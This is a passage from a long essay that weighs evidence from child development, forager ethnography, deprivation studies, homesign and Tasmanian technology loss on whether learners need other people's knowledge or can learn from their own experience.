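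Children who heard this spent about half their time on that function, whoever had discovered it. But those who had also watched a demonstration then tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action, compared with 5.8 for those who had made the discovery themselves and about six for those who received neither form of instruction. This suggests that a teacher can point out what matters without discouraging a child from looking further, provided the child has already begun to explore.

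The evidence for this is not very strong. Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children who couldn't or wouldn't find a function by themselves, so the groups that explored first contained only children willing to explore. When they compared all the instructed children with all the others, the instructed ones tried fewer things overall.

A teacher's wording also affects how closely children imitate. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* describes research in which children copied inefficient actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than "this is how she always does it". The first phrase presents the action as a custom, and the second as one person's habit.

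### Ten hours with Aka infants

Almost all of these children came from societies with schools, where adults are used to giving lessons. The anthropologist David Lancy reviewed accounts of childhood around the world and concluded that teaching has "largely been superfluous" in passing on culture. He found that even deliberate demonstration was rare in those accounts. In his view, children in small-scale societies learn mainly by watching adults work and joining in.

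*Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* (Hewlett and Roulette, 2016) looked for teaching in videos of the Aka, who hunt and gather in the forests of central Africa. Barry Hewlett filmed ten infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each. The researchers counted an act as teaching if a caregiver changed her behaviour to help the infant learn a skill or piece of knowledge. Shouting "snake" at the sight of a snake would not count, even if an infant learned from it, because the purpose is to warn people.

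They found 169 acts of teaching in 112 episodes, or about 11 episodes an hour. Episodes lasted 20 seconds on average, but nearly half lasted less than three. Caregivers showed infants how to dig for yams, cut with a knife, build a fire and hold a baby. In one episode, an infant was chopping food quickly with a knife while a parent sat beside her. The parent silently reached over and adjusted her arm for a few seconds.

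Hewlett had worked with the Aka for 40 years without realising how often they taught infants. Observers using older methods could easily miss such brief acts, especially when recording many kinds of behaviour at once. Aka values may help explain why the lessons were so short. The Aka think it wrong to tell anyone what to do, including a child, and their word for guidance, *mateya*, implies that the child is free to ignore it.

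The infants received the signals that Csibra and Gergely describe, but in a different mix. Caregivers often pointed and touched, but they explained something in words only six times in ten hours and never used the sing-song tone. Infants who received more of this kind of teaching also imitated more. That link is uncertain because there were only ten infants, and attention could explain it just as well as a special readiness for teaching.

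The hourly rate is probably too high for an ordinary day, because Hewlett and Roulette filmed mostly in the morning and late afternoon, when adults were relaxing in camp. A civil war prevented them from going back to film more infants. They cite research suggesting that teaching falls to two or three episodes a day as children get older, but older children may still need teaching for harder skills. *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill* (Lew-Levy, Bombjaková and colleagues, 2022) reports that teaching helps adolescents learn to hunt with spears among the BaYaka, who are foragers in the Congo Basin.

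### What counts as teaching

Lancy and Hewlett disagree more about what counts as teaching than about what adults do. Lancy and his colleague Annette Grove describe a Warao father in South America who corrects his son's hand while the boy learns to build a canoe. Hewlett would call this teaching, but Lancy and Grove don't, because the father explains so little in words.

Kline traces the dispute to the different questions researchers ask. Anthropologists who compare village life with school tend to look for the features of a classroom. Psychologists often ask what a teacher has to understand about the learner's mind, while biologists look for behaviour that evolved because it helps others learn. In a standard example, adult meerkats bring their pups dead scorpions, then live ones without stings, and finally intact ones as the pups grow up.

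| Approach | What counts as teaching | The Warao father | The meerkat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom-based (Lancy and Grove) | Explicit instruction, usually in words | No | No |
| Mental | One individual intends another to learn | Yes | No |
| Biological (Caro and Hauser) | Changing one's behaviour only around a novice, for no immediate gain, so that the novice learns sooner or better | Yes, if the boy learns from it | Yes |
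| Natural pedagogy | Communicating general knowledge to a learner who takes it as such | Yes, if the boy takes it as a general lesson | No |
| Hewlett and Roulette | Changing one's behaviour to help another learn | Yes | Yes |

Kline prefers a broad biological definition of teaching, and she sorts kinds of teaching by the problem each one solves. A child may need to get close enough to watch, so women cooking in Fiji let children stick their hands into the bowls. A child may also need a chance to practise something too hard for them, as when a Fijian man helped his four-year-old nephew haul water from a well, slowly and with a lot of spilling. Adults can also direct a child's attention, praise or scold the child, or explain something outright, as when one father told his eight-year-old daughter how to remove a turtle's intestine.

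This is a useful way to compare societies, but it makes it much easier to conclude that everyone teaches. If tolerating a child's hands in the bowl can count as teaching, a society without any teaching would be surprising. Kline does require adults to be more tolerant than usual when the child has something to learn, and she calls her examples candidates rather than clear evidence. She also notes that nobody had yet shown by systematic observation that teaching happens in every society.

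### What teaching adds to watching

A learner can draw conclusions from a teacher's choice of examples, including where a word stops applying. Zsoldos and Király describe an experiment by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum in which children learned a new word for an unfamiliar object. When a teacher applied the word to three identical objects, the children took it to mean only objects exactly like those. When the children picked out three identical objects themselves, they gave the word a broader meaning, apparently because they regarded the match as a coincidence.

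Correction is especially valuable when a mistake has no visible effect, or when the effect comes too late. Fijian custom forbids touching another person's head. A toddler who does so feels nothing unusual, so she can learn the rule only from how people react. The Warao boy might not connect a sore wrist with how he held the adze that morning, but his father can move the boy's hand before the pain starts.

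Teaching children about a danger before they face it can also let them learn safely. Kline describes fathers among the Slavey, an indigenous people of northern Canada, who quiz their sons about which route to take in different ice conditions. A boy who answers wrongly gets a mild scolding and another try instead of falling through the ice, which is a safer way to learn than experience could have offered the sailors on King William Island.

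People can pick up many other skills without such help. *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo*, which also used video, found that teaching passed on abstract information, while children learned visible skills by observing and imitating. The girl can see how her aunt strikes a nut, but she can't tell by looking at a nut in a stream how many days it has been soaking.

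### Sutton's objection to school

Sutton sets school aside because it comes late and only humans have it. Both reasons hold for classroom teaching but not for teaching under the broader definition, since Aka infants are taught at around their first birthday and meerkats teach their pups. He could accept the broader definition and still say that teaching plays a minor part, but he couldn't dismiss it as an invention of schools.

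The Aka recordings give him some support on quantity, since in an average hour infants received 3.8 minutes of teaching and spent more than nine minutes practising skills. But minutes are a poor measure of learning, because a child can learn more from a few seconds of advice than from an hour of practice. Hewlett and Roulette recorded what caregivers offered and did not measure what the infants learned, so we can't tell from their study what share of an Aka child's knowledge comes from teaching.

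Teaching also doesn't always provide the examples of correct behaviour that Sutton says are missing from ordinary life. Of the 169 acts, 71 were demonstrations or the kind of signalling that Csibra and Gergely describe, so caregivers often showed infants what to do. Another 39 were praise or disapproval, which works more like reward. In other cases an adult handed over a knife or digging stick and let the infant try it.

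On 17 occasions, caregivers also took hold of an infant and moved her body, for instance to teach her to dance. This is as close as anyone can come to giving a learner the right movement directly, but the infant still has to learn to repeat it herself.

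## What children and foragers learn by exploring and practising

An aunt may guide a girl's hand once, then leave her to crack the next hundred nuts alone. The girl could learn more from this practice than from the lesson, provided she learns something from each attempt. Experiments suggest that young children are good at learning from their own attempts, partly because they choose to investigate what they don't yet understand.

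### Banging the ball that went through a wall

In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds objects that seemed to break the laws of physics. A ball appeared to roll through a solid wall, or a toy went behind one screen and came out from behind another without crossing the gap. Other babies saw similar but ordinary events. According to the summary in *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events*, babies who had seen the impossible version explored the object more afterwards, even when they had new objects to play with, and were more likely to learn something new about it.

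What they did with the object also depended on what they had seen: they tended to bang a ball that had seemed to pass through a wall, but to drop a toy that had seemed to float. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that psychologists still disagree about whether babies look longer at such events because they are impossible or because they look different. An unusual appearance might hold a baby's attention, but it would hardly explain why she bangs one toy and drops another. *Exploring individual differences in infants’ looking preferences for impossible events* reports that babies vary greatly in how long they look at impossible events.

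Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz studied preschoolers' curiosity in 2007, using a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. Some children saw what each lever did separately. Others saw both levers go down together and both toys pop up, so they couldn't tell which lever did what. The experimenters then put out a new box beside the old one. Children who knew what each lever did mostly played with the new box, but children who had only seen the levers pressed together preferred returning to the old one. They had more to learn from it, because pressing one lever alone would show what that lever did.

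Both experiments support Sutton's picture of a learner who predicts what will happen and checks the prediction. But a ball rolling through a wall can surprise a baby only if she already expects walls to be solid. Many psychologists think babies are born with such expectations. If so, evolution gives a child some of her prior expectations before she has copied anyone or tried much for herself.

### Why a long childhood might pay

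The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks childhood evolved as a protected time for exploring. Foragers have to divide their time between exploiting what already works and exploring for something better. Gopnik's solution, as Lew-Levy and Amir describe it in *Children as agents of cultural adaptation*, is to explore widely when young and exploit the results as an adult.

She compares this to simulated annealing, a method that computers use to search for good solutions. The program keeps making small changes to its current solution. It accepts any improvement, but it also accepts a change that makes things worse by an amount Δ with probability

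e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a "temperature" that starts high and falls as the search goes on. Suppose the girl gets five kernels an hour by biting nuts open and would get only four on her first day of hammering. At a temperature of 2, she has a 61 per cent chance of accepting the loss and trying the hammer. At 0.2, the chance is below 1 per cent, and she will probably keep biting, even if a month's practice with the hammer would bring her twenty kernels an hour.

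A learner at high temperature chooses more randomly, so it makes many bad choices, and someone has to bear the consequences. Adults feed children and protect them from many dangers, so a child can spend an afternoon on a method that fails and still have supper. Burke and Wills, by contrast, had to experiment with nardoo when they had little else to eat.

Some evidence fits the theory. Lew-Levy and Amir cite a study of people aged 5 to 55 which found that their ways of learning changed quickly in childhood and levelled off in adulthood, much as a search settles over time. They also cite experiments in which younger children were better than adults at inferring unlikely explanations. That flexibility could help an explorer, but inferring a surprising explanation from evidence is a different skill from finding the evidence.

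Children do much worse when they have to invent a particular tool. In one well-known test, a child can get a prize out of a narrow tube by bending a pipe cleaner into a hook, but children don't reliably think of this until they are about eight. BaYaka children and children from the neighbouring Bandongo, who fish and farm, also did badly at it, although they made new things out of pipe cleaners when they played together. Free exploration seems better suited to finding something interesting than to finding the one thing a task requires, such as a week-long soak.

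### Playgroups and what they know

In laboratory studies, children explore for a few minutes while an experimenter watches. In foraging societies, children aged about three to twelve spend most of the day in mixed-age groups with little supervision. Aka infants may get several short lessons an hour, but Aka children do nearly three-quarters of their forest play out of adults' sight. Most Tsimane parents in Bolivia, who forage and grow crops, say they often don't know exactly where their children are, though they can usually rule out some places.

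Lew-Levy and Amir argue that groups of forager children have their own *peer cultures*, bodies of knowledge that they create and pass on among themselves. When researchers asked Baka foragers in Cameroon about local wildlife, the children named small mammals and birds that the adults did not. Adults said that mice and small birds were the children's business and that children kept inventing new names for them. BaYaka children make slingshots from rubber vines to hunt songbirds, which adults don't bother to hunt. Hadza children in Tanzania catch weaver birds in sticky traps.

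Children can also pass on among themselves knowledge that adults have stopped using. Until the 1970s, young San men in southern Africa played a game of throwing leather-tipped sticks at a mound of sand. In 2012 an anthropologist watched a group of San boys hunting in play with sticks they had tipped with bark. Baka boys still play with kinds of trap that their fathers have largely given up.

The example that most favours learning from experience comes from the Matsés of the Amazon. They used to avoid the rivers, where they sometimes met violent outsiders, but from the 1970s they began to settle on the banks. Their children played in the water, learned to handle small canoes in strong currents, and became good at fishing. The adults kept hunting in the forest and didn't consider fish proper food. They could hardly have taught their children these river skills, because they had avoided rivers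 in their own childhoods, though the canoe technology may have come from outsiders.

Adults can also learn from children's exploration. In the 1990s, Zinacantec Maya girls in Mexico were increasingly learning to weave by asking sisters and cousins for help when they wanted it, rather than under their mothers' close direction. These girls wove more varied patterns, and some mothers and grandmothers copied them. Similarly, the children in Bonawitz's experiment discovered more when nobody had given them a complete lesson. But the girls could by then sell unusual designs, which would have encouraged variety regardless of who taught them.

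Lew-Levy and Amir acknowledge that research on whether peer cultures help whole communities is limited, and they offer several of these cases as illustrations. The examples also support Sutton's view less than they might seem to, because much of what children learn without adults is still cultural learning. A six-year-old in a playgroup, for example, can watch a ten-year-old set a trap and then try it herself. When researchers ask children who taught them, the children mostly name adults, especially their parents.

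*Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* (Hagen, 2026) cites research in which observers followed Hadza children on foraging trips and found that they often gathered more calories in a day than an adult needs. It also cites a comparison of child foragers in 28 societies, which found that by adolescence they were as productive as young adults at collecting fruit, fish and shellfish, but took longer to become good at digging tubers and hunting game.

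### How old the best hunters are

Hunting should therefore be a good place to look for the effects of long practice. Henrich put the best hunters at 36 to 40, well past their physical peak. He told Patel that their advantage over younger men is knowing how hundreds of animals behave and what their tracks look like. In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) compiled 23,747 results from 1,821 hunters at 40 sites, a much larger set of records than any before it.

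Nobody can observe skill directly, so they estimated it from what hunters brought home, allowing for things such as the length of the trip and the use of dogs and guns. They described skill S at age x as the product of something that grows and something that declines:

S(x) = e^(−mx) × (1 − e^(−kx))^b

The first part falls at a rate m as the body ages. The second part rises with age at a rate k and covers knowledge, strength and anything else that improves as a hunter matures. The parameter b sets how much these improvements matter.

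The average hunter peaked at 33, a little earlier than Henrich's range, but he already had 89 per cent of his maximum skill at 18 and didn't fall below that level until after 56. The average peak age differed a great deal between sites. It was 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of Papua New Guinea, 37 among the Aché of Paraguay, and 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia. Some hunters had only half the skill of others in the same community.

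Henrich's figure resembles an older estimate. Hagen explains that an influential theory of human life history, based on the data then available, put men's peak production at 35 to 40, and that Koster's team later found a faster rise and a flatter curve. A long climb to a late peak suggests that hunting takes decades to learn, whereas a man who has 89 per cent of his peak skill at 18 did most of his learning as a boy.

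The estimate for 18-year-olds is shaky, though. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* reports that only 7 per cent of the observations came from people under 20, and 0.2 per cent from children under 10, so the early part of the curve depends heavily on the formula. The Aché alone supplied more than 14,000 of the records. At most sites, researchers also compared men of different ages instead of following the same men as they grew older. The effect of skill on the harvest varied from place to place, so 89 per cent of maximum skill need not mean 89 per cent of the maximum harvest, and an 18-year-old could be fairly skilled and still fail to feed himself.

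Even a perfectly accurate skill curve wouldn't show how hunters learned. For example, a made-up hunter with k at 0.1, b at 2 and m, the rate of physical decline, at 0.01 reaches peak skill at about age 30. If m is halved to 0.005, the peak moves to about 37, although he learns at the same rate. A late peak may therefore mean slow learning or slow ageing.

The gap between the age when hunters peak physically and the age when they peak in skill is also less clear than Henrich suggested. He was thinking of speed and eyesight, but Koster and colleagues note that strength and ecological knowledge both level off near age 33. Their data can't separate the two, because they knew only the age of most hunters. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* notes that some foraging tasks need more strength and others more knowledge. Knowing more may not always bring in more food, either. *Foraging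 and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* found that individuals' ecological knowledge did not improve their returns.

Even if a man hunts better at 33 than he did at 18 because he has learned more, his improvement doesn't show how he learned. He has had fifteen more years of his own hunts, which fits Sutton's view, but also fifteen more years of hunting with older men, hearing them argue about tracks and watching where they chose to wait, which fits Patel's. To separate the two kinds of learning, researchers would have to follow the same hunters for years and record how often they hunted, with whom, and what anyone told them.

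### Recipes and skills

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that we should expect to separate them so neatly. His *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (2023) distinguishes a recipe, a fixed procedure, from a skill, which lets a person deal with situations she hasn't met before. Soaking the bitter nut for a week is a recipe. A girl can follow it without knowing why it works, and she should not improvise. Striking the nut takes skill because nuts and stones differ, so she has to adjust each blow to the nut and stone she is using.

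Sterelny thinks that Henrich and others have concentrated too much on recipes. A tracker must be able to read faint, broken and overlapping prints in combinations she has never seen. She learns to do this by spending time with experts, seeing what they notice, listening to their discussions and practising. Some Aboriginal children in Australia played a game in which one made a track and the others guessed what it was. A tracker can't learn to read prints by copying an expert's movements, because good trackers don't make any special ones. Even in toolmaking, where a learner can copy some movements, Sterelny considers imitation "at most one aspect" of acquiring the skill. Someone learning to shape a stone blade also learns from the stone each time she hits it and it breaks in the wrong place.

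Sterelny also draws a different lesson from the lost explorers. He thinks an observant person could discover almost any single fact a forager knows, but not all of them. Foragers often recognise hundreds of plants, sometimes thousands, and someone who learned about one new plant a week would need 19 years to reach a thousand. This is a different obstacle from having to get eight steps right at once to catch a seal. Other people's knowledge helps with both, but a machine that could gather simple facts very quickly would overcome Sterelny's obstacle more easily than the other.

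In his view, learners need both practice and what he calls a learning niche, surroundings that make practice safe and informative. BaYaka children can pick up any blade that nobody is using, to cut, dig or just play with. They try it out together, get advice from slightly older friends and see adults using blades in the open camp. By six or seven they have had hundreds of chances to learn from all these sources. A child doesn't have to copy anyone exactly on any one occasion, because anything they miss or misunderstand will soon come up again.

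Sterelny draws on field reports from many forager societies, but he hasn't tested what happens when a child has only the blades or only the company. His account explains how children could pass on difficult skills reliably without being perfect imitators. It also fits poorly with the idea that people copy first and practise later, since a BaYaka child does both on the same afternoon with the same blade.

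The arrangement depends on adults being productive enough to let children play. Sterelny notes that in many farming and herding communities, children approaching their teens have to work instead, and he once saw some looking after goats in Namibia.

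## What children lack when they grow up without other people's knowledge

To find out whether a BaYaka child learns more from her blade or from her friends, a researcher would have to take one of them away. That would be cruel. It would also be hard to keep a child from learning from other people, because a baby dies unless someone feeds her, and whoever feeds her also talks to her, smiles at her and hands her things. Researchers therefore have to study misfortunes that have already happened, most of which deprived children of several things at once.

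### Victor and Genie

In 1800 a boy of about twelve, who had apparently lived wild for years, came out of the woods in the Aveyron region of southern France. A doctor, Jean Itard, named him Victor and spent about five years teaching him. Victor learned to dress himself, lay the table and match written words to objects, but he hardly learned to speak. Genie, a girl in Los Angeles, spent most of her first thirteen years shut in a bedroom, where her father often tied her to a chair and beat her for making noise. After the authorities found her in 1970, she learned many words and combined them into short phrases, but she never mastered grammar.

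Both stories suggest that a child who misses language early can't fully make up for it later. But hunger or violence may also have harmed these children, and either may have had a disability from birth. Philippe Pinel, a leading physician of the time, believed Victor was born with one, and that might be why his family abandoned him. Genie's father thought she was disabled before he locked her away. Nobody tested either child before the isolation, so it's impossible to tell how much of the harm the isolation caused.

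### Out of the orphanage and into a family

Researchers can't deprive children of other people for an experiment, but the Bucharest Early Intervention Project could find families for children who lacked them in Romania, where state institutions cared for large numbers of abandoned children. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) describes such institutions as having too few carers, little stimulation and routines so rigid that all the children might eat, sleep and use the toilet at the same times.

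The team screened 187 children under 31 months old from Bucharest's six institutions for young children, and excluded 51 with medical conditions such as genetic syndromes. They drew numbers from a hat to assign 68 of the remaining 136 to foster care and the other 68 to stay in the institutions. Bucharest had almost no foster families, so the team recruited 56. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their parents.

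A draw from a hat decided which children got a family, so it is reasonable to attribute later differences between the two groups to their care. Families who choose a child to adopt may pick a healthy or lively one, which could also explain such differences.

At 42 months, the team calculated a developmental quotient for each child:

DQ = 100 × (age at which a typical child performs this well) ÷ (the child's own age)

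The children assigned to foster care averaged about 86, performing like typical children of 36 months. Those assigned to the institutions averaged 77, equivalent to about 32 months. The researchers switched to IQ tests at later ages, and *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports the scores at 18.

| Age at test | Assigned to institution | Assigned to foster care | Always with their families |
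|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 77.1 | 85.7 | 103.4 |
| 54 months | 73.3 | 81.0 | 109.3 |
| 18 years | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |

Figures in different rows can't safely be compared because the tests differed, but the foster care group scored higher each time. Humphreys and colleagues estimated its advantage at age 18 to be 9 points, after allowing for a few people too impaired to take the test.

The 9-point difference probably understates the harm of staying in an institution, because most of the other group did not stay. Only 20 of the 68 were still in one at 54 months, and by age 18 all but 13 had moved to a family. The difference therefore reflects early placement in a good foster home compared with the care the others received, which often included a family later on. The larger gap between both groups and the children who had always lived with their parents is harder to interpret. The institutionalised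 children had weighed about 570 grams less at birth, for example, so some of their difficulties may have begun before they entered an institution.

Children who moved earlier did better at first. At 42 months, those placed before the age of 18 months averaged 94, and those placed after 30 months averaged 80. However, the early group had spent longer with their foster families. Nelson and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing children after about a year and a half in foster care, whatever their age on arrival. Those placed before 18 months still scored higher, by 90 to 83, but the difference could have been due to chance. The team concluded that earlier placement was better, but did not claim to have found a sensitive period after which recovery becomes much harder.

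*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines 7,088 observations from follow-ups to age 16–18. The advantage of foster care lasted, but the age at which children entered it mattered less as they grew up, on cognitive, physical and brain measures taken together. By adolescence, children who had stayed with their first foster family were doing better than those who had left. That may be because leaving a foster family is harmful, or because families found it harder to keep children who were already struggling.

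### Romanian children in British homes

After Romania's communist government fell in 1989, British families adopted many children from its institutions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of them, along with 52 children adopted within Britain. Most of the Romanian children had entered an institution in the first weeks of life. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* points out that this makes it unlikely that their parents gave them up because of an obvious disability. The children had spent an average of 12.5 months in institutions, and some had spent more than three years.

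The Romanian adoptees arrived badly stunted and far behind in their development, but *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* reports that many had largely caught up by the age of six. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) followed them into their twenties. Those who had spent less than six months in institutions had about as few problems as the British adoptees. Those who had stayed longer were more likely to have symptoms of autism, trouble with attention, emotional problems and an unusual readiness to approach strangers, but their cognitive impairment had not lasted, according to the summary in *Do natural experiments have an important future*.

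Several differences between the studies may explain why intelligence recovered in Britain but remained so low in Bucharest. The British adoptees went to relatively well-off homes and, on average, were adopted at a younger age. More than half of the Bucharest foster children eventually left their first foster family. The British study also had no random assignment, and a quarter of its Romanian sample was missing by adulthood, though there was no sign that those who dropped out were different.

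The children's recovery limits what either study can show about culture. An adopted child misses a year or two of other people's knowledge and then gets it from parents, friends and teachers. Her progress shows that she can start learning from others late, but not what she would have worked out if nobody had ever told her anything.

The institutions also deprived children of almost everything at once. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* describes children who were often malnourished, had minimal social contact and few toys, and spent their days confined to cots. A child in a cot can't watch adults use tools or try the tools herself, so Sutton could attribute her slow development to the lack of experience, and Patel to the lack of people.

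Humphreys and colleagues looked for what explained foster care's effect on IQ at 18. The quality of a child's care in early childhood statistically accounted for 49 per cent of the effect. In a separate analysis, how securely the child was attached to a caregiver accounted for 71 per cent. The children's height, weight and head size did not account for it, which counts somewhat against food as the main explanation, though the team couldn't rule out nutrition or schooling. But the care score combined warmth with how much the adult stimulated the child. Even if relationships were what mattered, they may have helped by giving children the confidence to explore and learn from experience.

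### Families without a shared language

Some deaf children can't be told anything in words, because their hearing parents don't sign, they can't hear enough to learn speech, and they never meet other deaf people. They can still run about, handle tools and watch their relatives work. They communicate with gestures they have largely made up, known as *homesign*.

Young homesigners mime actions and point a great deal, although *Creating a communication system from scratch* notes that one might expect a child in their position not to communicate at all. Homesigners also develop some grammar. *Communicating about quantity without a language model* (Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow, 2013) describes the devices homesigners use to express number, including changes in the shape and movement of the hand. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows a Nicaraguan boy, Julio, from the age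 of seven to twelve, as he began to mark grammatical differences with handshapes that had started as pictures of things. Julio rarely went to school, and the grandmother who paid him most attention didn't gesture much, so he had little to copy.

Other abilities don't seem to develop this way. Nicaraguan homesigners get on easily with friends and strangers and have watched people make mistakes all their lives, but *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* concludes that watching is not enough to teach them that another person can believe something untrue. In a standard test, participants predict where a woman will look for her keys if someone moved them while she was out. Hearing children usually pass such tests by about age five. Adults who fail may depend on language for this insight, or they may find it hard to understand what to do in a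 test with so few words.

### A language that began in a schoolyard

Before the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua stayed at home and rarely met one another, and no sign language developed among them. A special school in Managua expanded in 1977 and a vocational school opened in 1981. By then, more than 200 deaf students had enrolled. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success. The students combined their gestures into a new system when they talked with one another, and each year's new students learned it from those already there.

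The result was Nicaraguan Sign Language. Its oldest signers still sign much as they did when they were young, so researchers can compare age groups to see how the language grew. For *Children creating core properties of language* (2004), Senghas, Kita and Özyürek showed a cartoon to 30 deaf people, ten from each of three waves, and filmed them telling the story to a friend. They also filmed the gestures of ten hearing people telling it in Spanish.

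They studied events such as rolling down a hill, where rolling and descending happen together. A gesture can show both at once by circling the hand as it moves down, but languages usually split them up, as English does with "rolling" and "down". The team counted how often people showed the two at once and how often they showed one after the other.

| Group | Both at once | One after the other |
|---|---|---|
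| Hearing people's gestures | 100% | 0% |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Signers who joined 1984–1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

(Some rows add up to more than 100 because one description could do both.)

Separating the two creates ambiguity, because "roll, descend" could mean that the cat rolled and then went down. Some signers avoided this by repeating the first sign, signing "roll, descend, roll". This puts one sign inside another, as grammar does with phrases, and the hearing people never did it in their gestures.

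Senghas and colleagues conclude that children naturally break an event into parts and put the parts in order, even when the people around them don't. The comparison with hearing people is a little unfair, because they were also speaking, and their Spanish could separate manner from direction even when their gestures didn't. The difference between the waves is more convincing. Children who arrived in the mid-1980s normally signed manner and direction separately, although the older students they learned from mostly did not. Those older students, by then adolescents, never fully adopted the practice.

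This complicates a simple case for either human data or experience. Imitation doesn't explain the pattern, because it was too rare for the younger children to have copied. But nobody created the language alone. Homesigners also gesture all their lives, yet they develop only some of the features of a full language. The second wave of children got further by building on what the first had made.

### Numbers above three

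Exact numbers provide an even narrower test. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for them. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon found that the Pirahã did very badly at tasks involving more than three objects. The spread of their answers grew in proportion to the number of objects, as it does when people estimate. For example, if answers for 5 objects typically miss by 1, answers for 10 typically miss by about 2. But the Pirahã also have little use for exact numbers, so the missing words may not be the reason for their mistakes.

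Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, avoided this problem by testing four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 20 to 29. All four held jobs and earned money in a society that counts, and they could recognise notes and coins and judge their relative value. None had attended school regularly, so the team also tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school. They tested two deaf users of American Sign Language as well, to check that neither deafness nor wordless instructions caused any failures.

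When the homesigners could study a card for as long as they liked, they held up the right number of fingers every time for up to four objects. For sets of more than three, they were exactly right only 44 per cent of the time, though usually close. One of them, retelling a story about ten sheep, held up nine fingers. In matching tasks, they had to put out as many counters as the experimenter had, or knock on her fist as many times as she had knocked on theirs. When the number was above three, they got 33 per cent right, compared with 91 per cent for the unschooled hearing group and 94 per cent for the signers, who counted.

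The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size. The experimenter put objects in a box, held up fingers to show how many, and then stirred the objects, removed one, doubled them or left them alone. The homesigners nearly always repeated her gesture when the objects had been stirred or left alone. They never repeated it when the number had changed, and they usually adjusted their answer in the right direction. However, they lacked a reliable way to find the new number. They sometimes matched fingers to objects they could see, but they never used their fingers to keep track of knocks, where this would have helped most.

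Four people are a small sample, but the contrast with the unschooled hearing adults is large. Spaepen and colleagues point out that number words may not be the only remedy, since written numerals, an abacus or marks on a stick might also work. People normally get all of these inventions from others, and none of the four had reinvented one, despite having ten fingers and good reason to count.

### What develops anyway

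Homesigners still learn a lot by watching others, including how to use money, so their cases can't show what a child would do without any culture. But the cases roughly indicate which abilities depend on being told things.

People who grow up without a language to learn from still develop the urge to communicate, the use of pointing and mime, a sense of approximate quantity and an exact grasp of the smallest numbers. Language may still help with those smallest numbers, since *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that children who get a first language late do worse even with small sets. Grammar develops in part, and becomes much richer once children can learn from other signers. None of the four adults Spaepen's team tested had developed counting, and an understanding of false beliefs may not develop reliably either.

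The first group of abilities gives Sutton's view some support, as does how much structure children added to a language that lacked it. But counting is hard to dismiss as a small addition to basic learning. People need it to do the mathematics that he and Silver want machines to discover, and those who grew up without it did not develop it through twenty or more years of ordinary experience.

Someone must have invented counting, just as someone first worked out each part of the seal hunt, so a machine with far more attempts than a person gets might invent it too. Homesigners have experience with objects but lack number words, which is close to the reverse of a model trained only on text. Their difficulties show how much language can add to experience, but not how much a learner could learn from language alone.

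## Whether small and isolated groups lose their technology

The four Nicaraguan adults who never reinvented counting each had one lifetime and nobody to work on the problem with them. Some communities seem to have gone without valuable tools for decades or even millennia, even though they had more people and more time to recover lost knowledge. These communities are a better test than stranded explorers because they were at home and already knew the land.

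### Forty years without kayaks

The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes spent winters with the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland in 1853 and 1861. They reported that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses also lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. According to Boyd and colleagues, the Polar Inuit couldn't hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and had no efficient way to catch the Arctic char that filled the local streams.

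Their ancestors had owned all these tools. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make them, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered that the tools existed but couldn't make them, because they had no experts to learn from and no old kayaks to take apart.

In about 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, migrated to Greenland and reintroduced the tools there. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. Around 1900 their kayaks still looked like the large, broad boats of Baffin Island, not the small, sleek ones of West Greenland, which suggests that the Polar Inuit had copied the newcomers. Over the next half century their design moved back towards the West Greenland one.

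The Polar Inuit probably didn't give up the tools because they no longer needed them, since they took them up as soon as they could and had known all along what they were missing. Still, Boyd and colleagues are inferring the epidemic's role, and the population may have grown partly because migrants had joined it. Forty years is also a short time for a small, hungry group to work out how to build a kayak. The case is good evidence that people can fail to rebuild a useful tool for nearly two generations, but it can't show that they would never have managed it.

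### Ten thousand years behind the Bass Strait

Tasmania provides a much longer test. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left the Tasmanians on an island about four-fifths the size of Ireland, with some 200 kilometres of water between them and the mainland.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Men hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across Bass Strait had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and multi-pronged fishing spears. In cool weather the Australians wore snug possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their bare skin.

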